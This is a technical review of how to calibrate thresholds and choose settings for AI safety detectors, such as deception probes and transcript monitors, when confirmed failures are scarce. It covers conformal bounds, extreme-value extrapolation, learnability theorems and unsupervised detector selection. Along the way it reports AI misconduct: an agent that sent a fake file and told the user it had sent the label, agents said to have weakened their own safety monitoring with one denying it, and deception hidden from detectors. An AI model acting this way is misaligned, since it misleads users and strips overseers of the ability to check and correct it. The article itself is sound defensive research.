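# Setting thresholds and hyperparameters for AI safety detectors without labelled failures

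## What must be chosen, and why labelled failures are missing

A safety detector is a program that scores each input, output or run of an AI system and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers use detectors to catch failures such as a deceptive report, a harmful answer, or a task that an agent has abandoned without saying so. Some detectors are language models that read another model's transcript and rate how suspicious it is, and others are small classifiers that use numbers from inside the model. The developer has to choose the threshold and many other settings. In machine learning, people usually do this by trying several values on labelled examples and keeping whichever works best. This is easy for a spam filter, because spam is plentiful and people recognise it. But there may be no confirmed cases of deception by an AI system, so the developer has to choose the settings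 some other way.

### A probe that watches an assistant

When an AI assistant runs errands in a user's email and shopping accounts, the user sees its report of what it did but little of the work itself. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 477 tasks of this kind in simulated apps. Each task puts some pressure on the agent, such as an order from an apparent authority or a cap on the number of searches. One agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend but found that the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

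One way to catch this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Zhang and colleagues replayed finished transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the activations at layer 27. They fitted a logistic regression to these activations, which turns each vector into a single number that is higher when the vector is more similar to those from deceptive reports. A run's score is the highest number for any token in the assistant's text. The detector raises an alarm when $s(x) > \tau$, where $s(x)$ is the score of run $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the same rule with the sign reversed. Its monitor follows an answer while the model is still writing it, and raises an alarm at the first step where a safety signal drops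 below a fixed threshold.

The probe just described already has several hyperparameters, which are settings that the builder chooses and the fitting does not learn. It reads only layer 27, it takes the highest token score instead of the average, and its regression carries a penalty of a certain strength to keep the weights small. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made different choices. They used six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They also appended a question to the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". The wording of the question is also a hyperparameter. On one set of agent tasks, they asked whether the assistant had done anything the user had not requested. On another set, with longer runs, similar wording gave false alarms, so they asked about a hidden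 side task instead.

### Ranking and cutting

The hyperparameters affect how the detector ranks runs, and the threshold sets where to cut that ranking. If the builder moves the probe from layer 27 to layer 20, every run gets a new score and the order of the runs can change, so a lie that scored above an honest report may now score below it. Moving the threshold leaves the order unchanged, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

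Which probe a builder keeps can depend on which test set they have. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares probes built from different pairs of contrasting examples. A probe derived from the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.956 on one test set and 0.000 on another. A probe derived from role-played deception scored 0.393 and 0.640 on the same two.

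The usual measures of a detector depend either on its threshold or only on how it ranks cases. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of failures that do. Both rise as the threshold is lowered. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random failure scores above a random benign case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it depends only on the ranking.

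A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss most failures at the threshold its builder picks. Zhang and colleagues fitted one probe for falsification (explicit false claims), one for concealment and one for equivocation, and tested them on real runs by Google's Gemini models. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and the three together, with an alarm whenever any of them fired, had 0.943. The number of deceptive runs they caught depended heavily on the cut:

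| False-positive rate, per neutral turn | Falsification probe: caught, of 37 | All three probes: caught, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) |

Only the falsification probe's threshold changes between the top row and the bottom one. The right-hand column is lower, although it covers nearly the same set of deceptive runs. A likely reason is that each extra probe adds its own false alarms, so all the thresholds have to rise to keep the total within its limit. These percentages are rough because, with 37 positives, a single run changes them by almost three points.

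The unit of counting also matters. The table counts false alarms per conversation turn but catches per run, and a run in this benchmark lasts 16 turns on average. If every clean run had 16 turns, a false alarm rate of 1% per turn could affect as few as 1% of clean runs, if the alarms were all concentrated in the same few runs, or as many as 16%, if no run had more than one.

These measures also require different data. The FPR needs only benign examples, so a builder who has plenty of them can set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The TPR and the AUROC need failures. Without failures, the builder can estimate how often the detector will raise a false alarm but not how often it will miss a failure. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes of its own procedure that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the share of unsafe cases missed.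 Choosing the layer is harder still, because the best layer is the one that best separates failures from the rest. The builder therefore needs a proxy criterion, a quantity that can be computed without labelled failures and optimised in place of detection performance.

### What a false-positive rate means at scale

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day and deceives its user in 10 of them. A probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 9 of the 10 lies. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 requests answered honestly, or about 10,000. Only about one in every 1,100 flagged requests therefore involves a lie.

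The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of all cases that are failures, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

A detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90% has a precision of 0.09% when $\pi$ is 1 in 100,000. Its precision would be much higher in a typical experiment. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested their probes on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and on such a set this detector would have a precision of 99%.

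Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor and must fall to the order of 1 in 100,000 before a substantial share of alarms are real. On the figures above, that rate would produce 10 false alarms a day alongside 9 real ones, provided the TPR stayed at 90%. The TPR may well fall, since the falsification probe in the table lost four fifths of its detections when its FPR was lowered from 5% to 1%. Experiments with probes commonly use an FPR of 1% as a yardstick, but that is a thousand times Axelsson's rate and far too high for a busy service that sends every alarm to a person.

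The right threshold depends on what the alarm sets off, as well as on the detector. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* mentions halting the answer, passing the case to a stronger verifier and calling in a human reviewer as possible responses. Ten thousand needless checks by a second model would use some computing time, but cutting off ten thousand honest answers in the middle would be a serious fault in the product.

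### Why the labels are missing

Real failures are rare. OpenAI runs a monitor over its own staff's coding agents, which covered tens of millions of runs in five months, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which combine overreach with deception. Tests that pressure models to fail do not always produce failures either. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra deceived the user in 7 of the 405 runs that got a clear verdict, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. Better-behaved models therefore provide fewer examples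 for tuning the detectors that watch them. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who studied probes trained on as few as one to ten positive examples, set none aside for choosing hyperparameters in their main results, reasoning that a builder with so few could not spare them.

Some failures go unseen because the agent hides them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Concealment biases any collection of known failures towards the clumsy cases. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents missing from its catalogue because companies did not report or did not catch them. The bias may be growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in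 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

Other failures may not exist yet. The kind of deception that most worries safety researchers is strategic, where a model plans to mislead its overseers in pursuit of some goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it quite possible that current models never do this in natural settings. Labels are also missing for failures that nobody has thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some of these are discovered only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much its developer tests it beforehand.

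Even when people have a suspicious transcript, they may be unable to tell whether it shows a failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. Nothing in the visible text shows which one, so the label has to come from knowing how each model was made. Checking an agent's report against a log of its actions is easier, but it still leaves some cases undecided. The automated auditor in *AgentDecept*, a language model that votes three times on each run, reached no decisive verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, about ten times as many as it judged deceptive. The auditor also judges only whether a report misleads. Whether the model meant to mislead is harder to establish, for reasons Smith and colleagues explain at length.

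### What builders use instead

Five substitutes for labelled failures recur in the literature, and builders often combine them.

- Fitting on normal data. An anomaly detector learns only what benign cases look like and scores how unusual a new case is. A benign calibration set, a further batch of examples that the builder believes harmless, then supplies the threshold.
- Internal scores. The builder compares candidate detectors by a quantity that comes only from the data and the candidates' own outputs, for instance how closely each candidate's ranking agrees with the rankings of the others.
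- Stand-in labels. These mark a related but easier distinction. Because models rarely deceive of their own accord, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant contradicts something the context has already established, including many in which it lies under instruction or as part of a game.
- Synthetic failures. Someone makes or induces examples on purpose to resemble the failure. Zhang and colleagues had few real cases of concealment and equivocation, so they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 scenario templates and had it write deceptive dialogues with honest counterparts.
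- Red-team sets and the few real failures. Testers provoke attacks or misbehaviour, and the builder keeps the results out of training and uses them to check the detector. A handful of genuine incidents can serve the same purpose.

### Testing a choice made without labels

Researchers can test a substitute for labels only on data that has labels. They normally take a dataset with known failures, hide the labels, choose the settings using the substitute, and then use the labels to measure how well the chosen detector performs. They compare the result with oracle selection, which means choosing the settings using the true labels. The gap between the two is the performance lost by choosing without labels.

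A builder can use labelled failures to check whether a threshold set from benign data does nearly as well as the best possible one, but the check covers only failures that somebody has already found. In the deception probe's test, 37 of the 39 deceptive runs contained an explicit false claim that the execution log contradicted. Those runs would show the builder how well the threshold works on blatant false claims by Gemini models. At most two runs could be used to test it on an agent that stays strictly truthful but leaves out the one fact that matters.

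Every study of the question extrapolates from known failures to unknown ones, and the studies differ mainly in how far they extrapolate. Going from one batch of spam to the next is a much smaller step than going from a lie told on instruction to a lie that no one asked for. Mathematical results can do without labelled examples, but they need an assumption about how failures differ from normal data, which nobody can check until failures turn up. Logs from deployed systems contain real failures, but only those that the detector or an alert employee caught, and the true-positive rate also depends on the failures they missed.

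## Theory: what normal data alone can and cannot settle

A builder can use benign examples both to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate and to prove an upper limit on it. This proof works for any detector, even one that catches no failures.

### The quantile rule

Suppose the detector is finished and the builder has $m$ benign examples that were not used to fit it. The builder scores them, sorts the scores as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(m)}$, and sets the threshold at their $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the score that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use this rule in a monitor for agents that stop before a task is done, report no error and reply fluently. The monitor measures how far each step's activations lie from the average over successful runs, scores each run by its most unusual step,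 and flags runs that score above the 90% quantile of successful runs. Where other signals are available, such as tool errors, Naagarajan and Streif add them with equal weights, because tuning the weights would require labelled failures.

With few examples, the exact position of the threshold matters. If $m = 200$ and $\alpha$ is 1%, the plain quantile is the 198th score, with two scores above it. On average, a new benign case will exceed it 3 times in 201, or about 1.5% of the time, rather than the intended 1%.

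### Two guarantees for the false-positive rate

The figure of 3 in 201 comes from counting ranks. Suppose the calibration cases and the next benign case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next case is then equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the joint ranking, if there are no ties. Conformal prediction, the branch of statistics that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out at length, rests on this fact. To use it, the builder puts the threshold at $s_{(k)}$ with $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$. The next benign case raises an alarm only if it lands in one of the top $m+1-k$ places, so

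$$P(s_{\text{new}} > s_{(k)}) \le \frac{m+1-k}{m+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 200 examples and a target of 1%, $k$ is 199 and the probability is 2 in 201, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 examples, $k$ is larger than $m$, so no observed score is high enough and the detector never fires. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 successful runs on their main test set. With 64 held-out scores, a rank-based threshold can guarantee an average rate no lower than 1 in 65, or 1.5%.

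This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected, but the builder has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers this case, using the example of a company that buys one expensive clean dataset and must rely on it. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the true FPR of the chosen threshold follows a known distribution, $\text{Beta}(\ell, m+1-\ell)$ with $\ell = \lfloor (m+1)\alpha \rfloor$. The average guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the risk of an unlucky calibration set depends on its upper tail. With 200 calibration examples and a 1% target, one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold whose true FPR is above 2.35%.

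A builder who wants confidence in the threshold from their particular calibration set can use the same rule with a smaller $\alpha$, which Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate from the Beta distribution. This also requires a minimum number of benign scores. Even if the threshold is the highest of $m$ benign scores, it has a $0.99^m$ chance of falling below the true 99th percentile, and that chance is under 5% only when $m$ is at least 299.

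The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality takes another route. It compares the share of calibration scores below a value with the true share of benign cases below it, and it limits the largest gap over all values at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that gap is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

so the true FPR is at most $\alpha$ plus this amount. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses this form for a threshold set on safe data. At $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/400}$, or 9.6 percentage points, for 200 examples, and 1.4 points for 10,000. For a target of 1%, the two approaches compare as follows.

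| Benign calibration cases | Average FPR, by ranks | 95% limit, from the Beta distribution | 95% limit, from DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.35% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.17% | 2.4% |

The DKW limit is loose because its margin is the same at every threshold. A share $p$ estimated from $m$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With 200 cases, this is 3.5 percentage points at the median but 0.7 at a rate of 1%, so a margin wide enough for the median is far too wide for the tail. The rank-based result applies to a single threshold and uses the exact distribution there.

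The DKW limit covers every threshold at once, so the builder can look at all the scores and then move the threshold freely. Bates and colleagues derived limits that allow the same freedom and are much tighter in the tail. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, the lowest nominal rate available is 0.1%, which their correction raises to 0.46% and the DKW correction raises to about 4%.

### Very low false-alarm rates

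Most calibration sets are too small to set a threshold for Axelsson's rate of 1 false alarm in 100,000. The rank argument needs 99,999 benign cases, and a guarantee with 95% confidence needs about 300,000. A builder with fewer has to extrapolate beyond the highest score seen, and extreme-value theory provides a method for this.

Its central result here, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the scores above a high level $u$. For most common distributions, the amount $y$ by which they exceed $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

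$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that scores have an upper limit. The builder picks $u$, fits $\beta$ and $\xi$ to the $N_u$ scores above it, and solves for the threshold:

$$\tau = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha m}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

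Suppose 10,000 benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and the builder sets $u$ at 2.33, which leaves 100 scores above it. The correct threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is 4.26. The scores above $u$ exceed it by 0.34 on average. If the builder matches that average, a shape $\xi$ of $-0.1$ gives a threshold of 4.19 and a shape of $+0.1$ gives 5.36. An estimate of $\xi$ from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so the builder can hardly distinguish the two shapes using this data.

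The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same form beyond the data, which could easily be wrong for a language model's traffic. If one request in 50,000 comes from a novelist who wants a convincing monologue for a liar, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, and those requests may all score far above the fitted tail. A few unnoticed failures among the 100 highest "benign" scores would cause a different error by raising the threshold.

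### When benign traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future benign cases resemble the calibration set. The average guarantee requires only exchangeability. The Beta distribution and the DKW limit require independent draws from one distribution, and two hundred runs from a single customer would not qualify. A new model version, a new tool or a new group of users can break either assumption, and measured false-alarm rates drift in practice.

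Even without drift, the guarantee applies only to the average FPR across all benign cases. If 5% of the traffic is in Welsh, an overall FPR of 1% could mean 15% on Welsh requests and about 0.3% on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this when the number of groups is finite, but each group then needs its own calibration cases, at least 99 for a 1% rate. They also prove that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind at every value of a continuous feature.

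A detector can be recalibrated on live traffic to correct for drift, but that traffic has no labels and may contain failures. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that this limits what any such method can achieve. The proof compares two situations. In the first, there are no failures, but benign traffic has changed so that a share $\pi$ of it now looks like the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the old benign traffic. In the second, benign traffic is unchanged, and a share $\pi$ of all cases are failures that look like that same fraction. The unlabelled stream is identical in both situations, so any method without labels must treat them alike.

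Let $t$ be the share of these look-alike cases that the method flags. It must also flag at least $\alpha t$ of the old benign traffic, because the look-alikes match the top $\alpha$ of it. To respect the false-alarm limit in the first situation, it can flag no more than $\alpha$ of the whole stream, so

$$(1-\pi)\alpha t + \pi t \le \alpha, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad t \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

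In the second situation, $t$ is the true-positive rate. If failures are 5% of traffic, the ceiling is 69% for an FPR of 10% and 17% for an FPR of 1%. If failures are 10 in a million, the ceiling is close to 100% and hardly matters. Confusing drift with failure is therefore mainly a problem during a wave of attacks, when failures are common compared with the allowed FPR.

Some detectors compare new cases with a memory of past examples and add their own confident decisions to it. Balachandran models the share $\rho$ of wrong entries in such a memory. If the next entry is wrong with probability $a + b\rho$, the share settles at $a/(1-b)$ when $b$ is below 1, and otherwise the whole memory eventually fills with errors. With $a = 0.02$, the share settles at 4% for $b = 0.5$ but at 40% for $b = 0.95$. As a remedy, he proposes judging each new entry against a reference set that the detector never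 updates.

### Missed failures

A detector that ignores its input and fires at random 1% of the time satisfies every guarantee above. Its false positive rate stays at 1% however much the traffic drifts, but it catches only 1% of failures.

Real detectors can differ just as much without any sign of it in the benign data. Suppose a builder is choosing between layer 27 and layer 20 for the deception probe, and benign scores at both layers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% FPR is then 2.33 at both layers. Suppose failure scores have the same spread but average 3 at layer 27 and 0.5 at layer 20. The probe catches a share $1 - \Phi(2.33 - \mu)$ of failures, where $\mu$ is their average score and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 75% at layer 27 and about 3% at layer 20, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.64. More benign runs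 would not reveal the difference, because benign scores have the same distribution at both layers.

The identical benign scores are less contrived than they may look, because a builder can always give every detector the same flat benign distribution by replacing each score with its percentile among benign scores. This rescaling leaves the ranking and the alarms unchanged. It also removes any difference in how tidy two detectors' benign scores look, so that difference cannot affect which cases raise an alarm at a given FPR.

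Even at the good layer, layer 27, lowering the FPR to Axelsson's rate raises the threshold to 4.26 and reduces the share of failures the probe catches from 75% to 10%. Uncertainty in the extreme-value fit affects this share too, since the probe would catch 12% of failures with a threshold of 4.19 and 1% with a threshold of 5.36.

Several papers prove general versions of the same point. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) considers detectors that reduce each case to one number. If different cases can receive the same number, some abnormal distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data, and the detector's TPR on them equals its FPR. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers systems that meet conditions in deployment that their baseline data didn't cover. It constructs two systems that behave identically on the baseline data, although the hypothesis under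 test is true of only one. If a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis for that system with probability $\beta$, it correctly rejects it for the other with probability at most $\beta$.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* gives an artificial example in which the hyperparameter is the number of features a detector keeps. A detector that keeps only the feature most often active on safe inputs has an AUROC of 1. If it keeps all the features, its AUROC falls towards 0.5 as the number of noisy features grows. If unsafe inputs instead differed from safe ones only in the discarded features, the one-feature detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though the safe data would be exactly the same.

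### What each substitute assumes about failures

Let $f_0(x)$ be the density of benign cases at $x$, meaning how closely packed they are there, and $f_1(x)$ the density of failures. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector with the highest TPR at any given FPR ranks cases by $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. Benign data can be used to estimate $f_0$ but not $f_1$, so every substitute for labelled failures supplies a stand-in for $f_1$, explicitly or implicitly.

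Anomaly detectors that rank cases by how rare they are among benign data are optimal if failures are spread uniformly. The failure density $f_1$ is then a constant $c$, so the ratio $c/f_0(x)$ is highest where the benign density $f_0$ is lowest. Excess-mass and mass-volume scores, which compare anomaly detectors without labels, depend on the same assumption, because a detector scores better on them when it fits the benign data into a smaller volume.

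However, "uniformly" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the units. Suppose a detector uses only the length $L$ of an agent's final report, and benign lengths have density $e^{-L}$ in some unit. The density falls with length, so only long reports count as anomalous. If the builder measures $\log L$ instead, the density is highest at $L = 1$ and falls on both sides, so very short reports are anomalous too. An agent that gave up early and wrote one line would pass the first version and might trigger the second. Activations raise the same difficulty, since each layer is in effect a different choice of units. The uniformity assumption is also especially doubtful for deception, because a good lie resembles an honest report and so falls where benign cases are densest.

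Synthetic failures replace the uniform guess with an explicit one. If the builder generates them from a density $g$, the best ranking is by $g(x)/f_0(x)$, and the builder can choose between layers by how many synthetic failures each one catches. An explicit guess is easier to criticise and improve, but it can still be wrong. If the synthetic failures average 3 at layer 27 and the real ones average 0.5, the builder will expect to catch 75% but catch only 3%. The total variation distance between synthetic and real failures is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. The error in the estimated TPR is at most this distance, which nobody can measure without real failures.

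Stand-in labels are useful only if what works on them also works on real failures. A builder who picks the layer that best detects instructed lies assumes that spontaneous lies shift the activations in a similar way. A builder who picks the detector that agrees most with the others assumes that most of the candidates respond to the failure, and that they do not all react to something irrelevant, such as long answers. Red-team sets come closer to real failures, assuming future failures resemble the ones testers managed to provoke.

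### When detection is learnable from normal data

Learning theorists have asked how strong such an assumption has to be. They usually call the problem out-of-distribution detection, in which a learner sees examples from a normal distribution and must later pick out cases from an unseen one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the problem learnable if some algorithm approaches the best achievable error as normal examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. They prove that if every pair is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any non-trivial class of detectors. The result holds for both error at a threshold and AUROC, so it applies to choosing a layer as well as a threshold.

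Forbidding overlap between normal and abnormal cases does not always make the problem learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected neural networks, it does so if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, a learner could then wait until it had seen every normal input and flag everything else. The paper also covers the case of finitely many possible normal distributions. Learning is then possible exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector is close to the best on normal cases and on every permitted kind of abnormal case, which is partly a claim about failures.

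Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, loosen the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distribution. A learner may then succeed eventually without knowing in advance how much data will be enough. They also show that some assumptions are sufficient for learning, while others that sound similar are not.

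| Assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal regions do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
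| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

The known distance gives the simplest algorithm, which accepts any case within that distance of a normal example and flags the rest. It may need a great many examples, because the number of small balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the dimension, and a layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* shows that if only a few features vary among similar safe inputs, the number of safe examples needed depends mainly on how many features vary and only logarithmically on the total number of features. But its theorem compares the detector with one fitted to unlimited safe data, and that detector may itself be poor at recognising unsafe inputs.

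*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on probes. It studies learning from examples of one class, which here would be the benign one, and notes that such examples give no information about the region outside that class. The analysis uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from examples of both classes. Learning from one class also requires the family formed by intersecting the classifiers to have a finite VC dimension, by an older theorem that the paper builds on.

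Linear probes fail this test in two or more dimensions. Each probe divides the space with a flat boundary, and intersecting the regions these boundaries define produces polygons and their higher-dimensional equivalents. These shapes can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite. Linear probes are therefore impossible to learn from benign runs alone, although they are easy to learn from benign and failed runs together. A boundary could fit on any side of a cluster of benign points, and nothing in the cluster shows which side the failures are on.

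These worst-case theorems prove that some arrangement of failures defeats every method, but they don't establish whether real failures are arranged that way. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That may be right, but finding out whether deception or sabotage by an AI system shares those properties again requires information about failures.

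A builder can therefore use benign data to set a threshold for a detector already chosen, and can state its false-alarm rate, with a confidence level, for as long as the traffic stays the same. The builder needs a claim about failures to prefer layer 27 to layer 20, for instance that spontaneous lies move the activations in the same direction as instructed ones. Choosing the detector with the steadiest false-alarm rate across batches of benign data doesn't remove the need for such a claim, because no detector can beat a random number generator on that criterion.

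## Benchmark studies: choosing anomaly detectors by unsupervised scores

A label-free rule might still pick good detectors on the data people actually have, even if no such rule can work for every possible failure. Anomaly detection researchers have looked for such rules using medical records, sensor readings and handwritten digits with labelled anomalies. They hide the labels, fit a pool of candidate detectors, keep the one with the best internal score, and then use the labels to check the choice.

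Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, compared seven families of internal score in this way. To be useful, a score has to beat random choice from the pool. It should also beat always using the same popular detector, which requires fitting only one.

### Scores that judge one detector at a time

Marques, Campello and colleagues (2015), in *On the internal evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection*, proposed a score called IREOS, which rewards a detector for flagging cases that are easy to separate from the rest. For each case $x_j$, the method trains a support-vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, to separate that one case from all the others. The result is a separability $p(x_j, \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the boundary can bend. The method also converts the detector's scores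 into weights $w_j$, which are close to zero for cases that the detector ranks as normal. IREOS is the weighted average separability, averaged again over $n_\gamma$ values of $\gamma$:

$$\text{IREOS} = \frac{1}{n_\gamma}\sum_{l=1}^{n_\gamma} \frac{\sum_j p(x_j,\gamma_l)\, w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A harmless oddity can distort this score. If a sample contains a single request in Welsh, that request is easy to separate from the rest, so flagging it raises a detector's score. Repeated failures cause the opposite error. Fifty runs that use the same trick lie close together, so each one is hard to separate from the other forty-nine. IREOS has a setting for the size of such clumps, but the builder has to guess it.

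The excess-mass and mass-volume criteria measure how tightly a detector encloses the bulk of the data. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, defines them for a score $s$ that is high for normal cases. The mass-volume curve gives the smallest volume of input space in which the detector can hold a share $\alpha$ of the data:

$$MV_s(\alpha) = \min_u \text{Vol}\{x : s(x) \ge u\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(s(X) \ge u) \ge \alpha.$$

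The excess-mass curve instead charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume and finds the best trade:

$$EM_s(t) = \max_u \left[ P(s(X) \ge u) - t\,\text{Vol}\{x : s(x) \ge u\} \right].$$

A good detector should have a low mass-volume curve and a high excess-mass curve. Both criteria favour the detector that would be best if anomalies were spread uniformly. Goix averages the mass-volume curve over $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.999.

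Goix tested these scores on three detectors and 12 datasets. Excess mass ranked the detectors in the same order as AUROC in 28 of 36 pairwise comparisons, compared with 18 expected by chance. He concluded that "we (almost) do not need labels". On the wilt dataset, however, excess mass completely reversed the AUROC ranking, placing a detector with an AUROC of 0.325 first and one with 0.698 last. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may form a cluster near the normal data, and convincing lies could well do the same.

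Volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. For his larger datasets, Goix drew five features at random, computed the criteria on those, and averaged over 50 draws. This makes the calculation feasible, but it misses any pattern involving more than five features.

Cluster measures use nothing but the detector's scores. The builder puts the highest scores in one group, $C_o$, and the rest in another, $C_i$, and checks whether the groups are compact and far apart. The Xie–Beni index does this by dividing the spread within the groups by the squared distance between their means, $c_o$ and $c_i$:

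$$XB = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_o}(s_j - c_o)^2 + \sum_{j \in C_i}(s_j - c_i)^2}{n\,(c_o - c_i)^2}.$$

A lower index is better. Ma and colleagues point out that a detector that gives every case a random score of 0 or 1 would look good on such measures. Suppose it gives a 1 to 50 random runs out of 1,000 and the builder puts the top 50 in $C_o$. Neither group has any spread, so the index is 0, the best possible value, even though the detector is guessing. Passing a real detector's scores through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the cut can also bring the index close to 0, because nearly all the scores move close to 0 or 1. The detector is no better, since the order of its scores stays the same.

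### Scores based on agreement

Other internal scores use the whole pool, on the theory that good detectors resemble one another because they all approximate the same truth. ModelCentrality gives candidate $i$ its average similarity to the other $N-1$ candidates:

$$MC_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \ne i} B_{ik},$$

where $B_{ik}$ measures how similarly candidates $i$ and $k$ rank the cases, for instance by a rank correlation. The winner is the candidate at the centre of the pool. Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) takes the median similarity to a sample of other candidates. Its inventors used it to find settings that give stable results when training restarts from a different random state. Ma and colleagues compared different detectors and settings instead, and they doubt that the premise still holds, since detectors need tuning precisely because their results change with their settings.

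HITS, an algorithm for ranking web pages, gives more weight to trusted candidates. If $r_{ij}$ is the position of case $j$ in candidate $i$'s ranking, with 1 the most anomalous, the method alternates between two updates until the values settle:

$$a_j \propto \sum_i \frac{h_i}{r_{ij}}, \qquad h_i \propto \sum_j \frac{a_j}{r_{ij}}.$$

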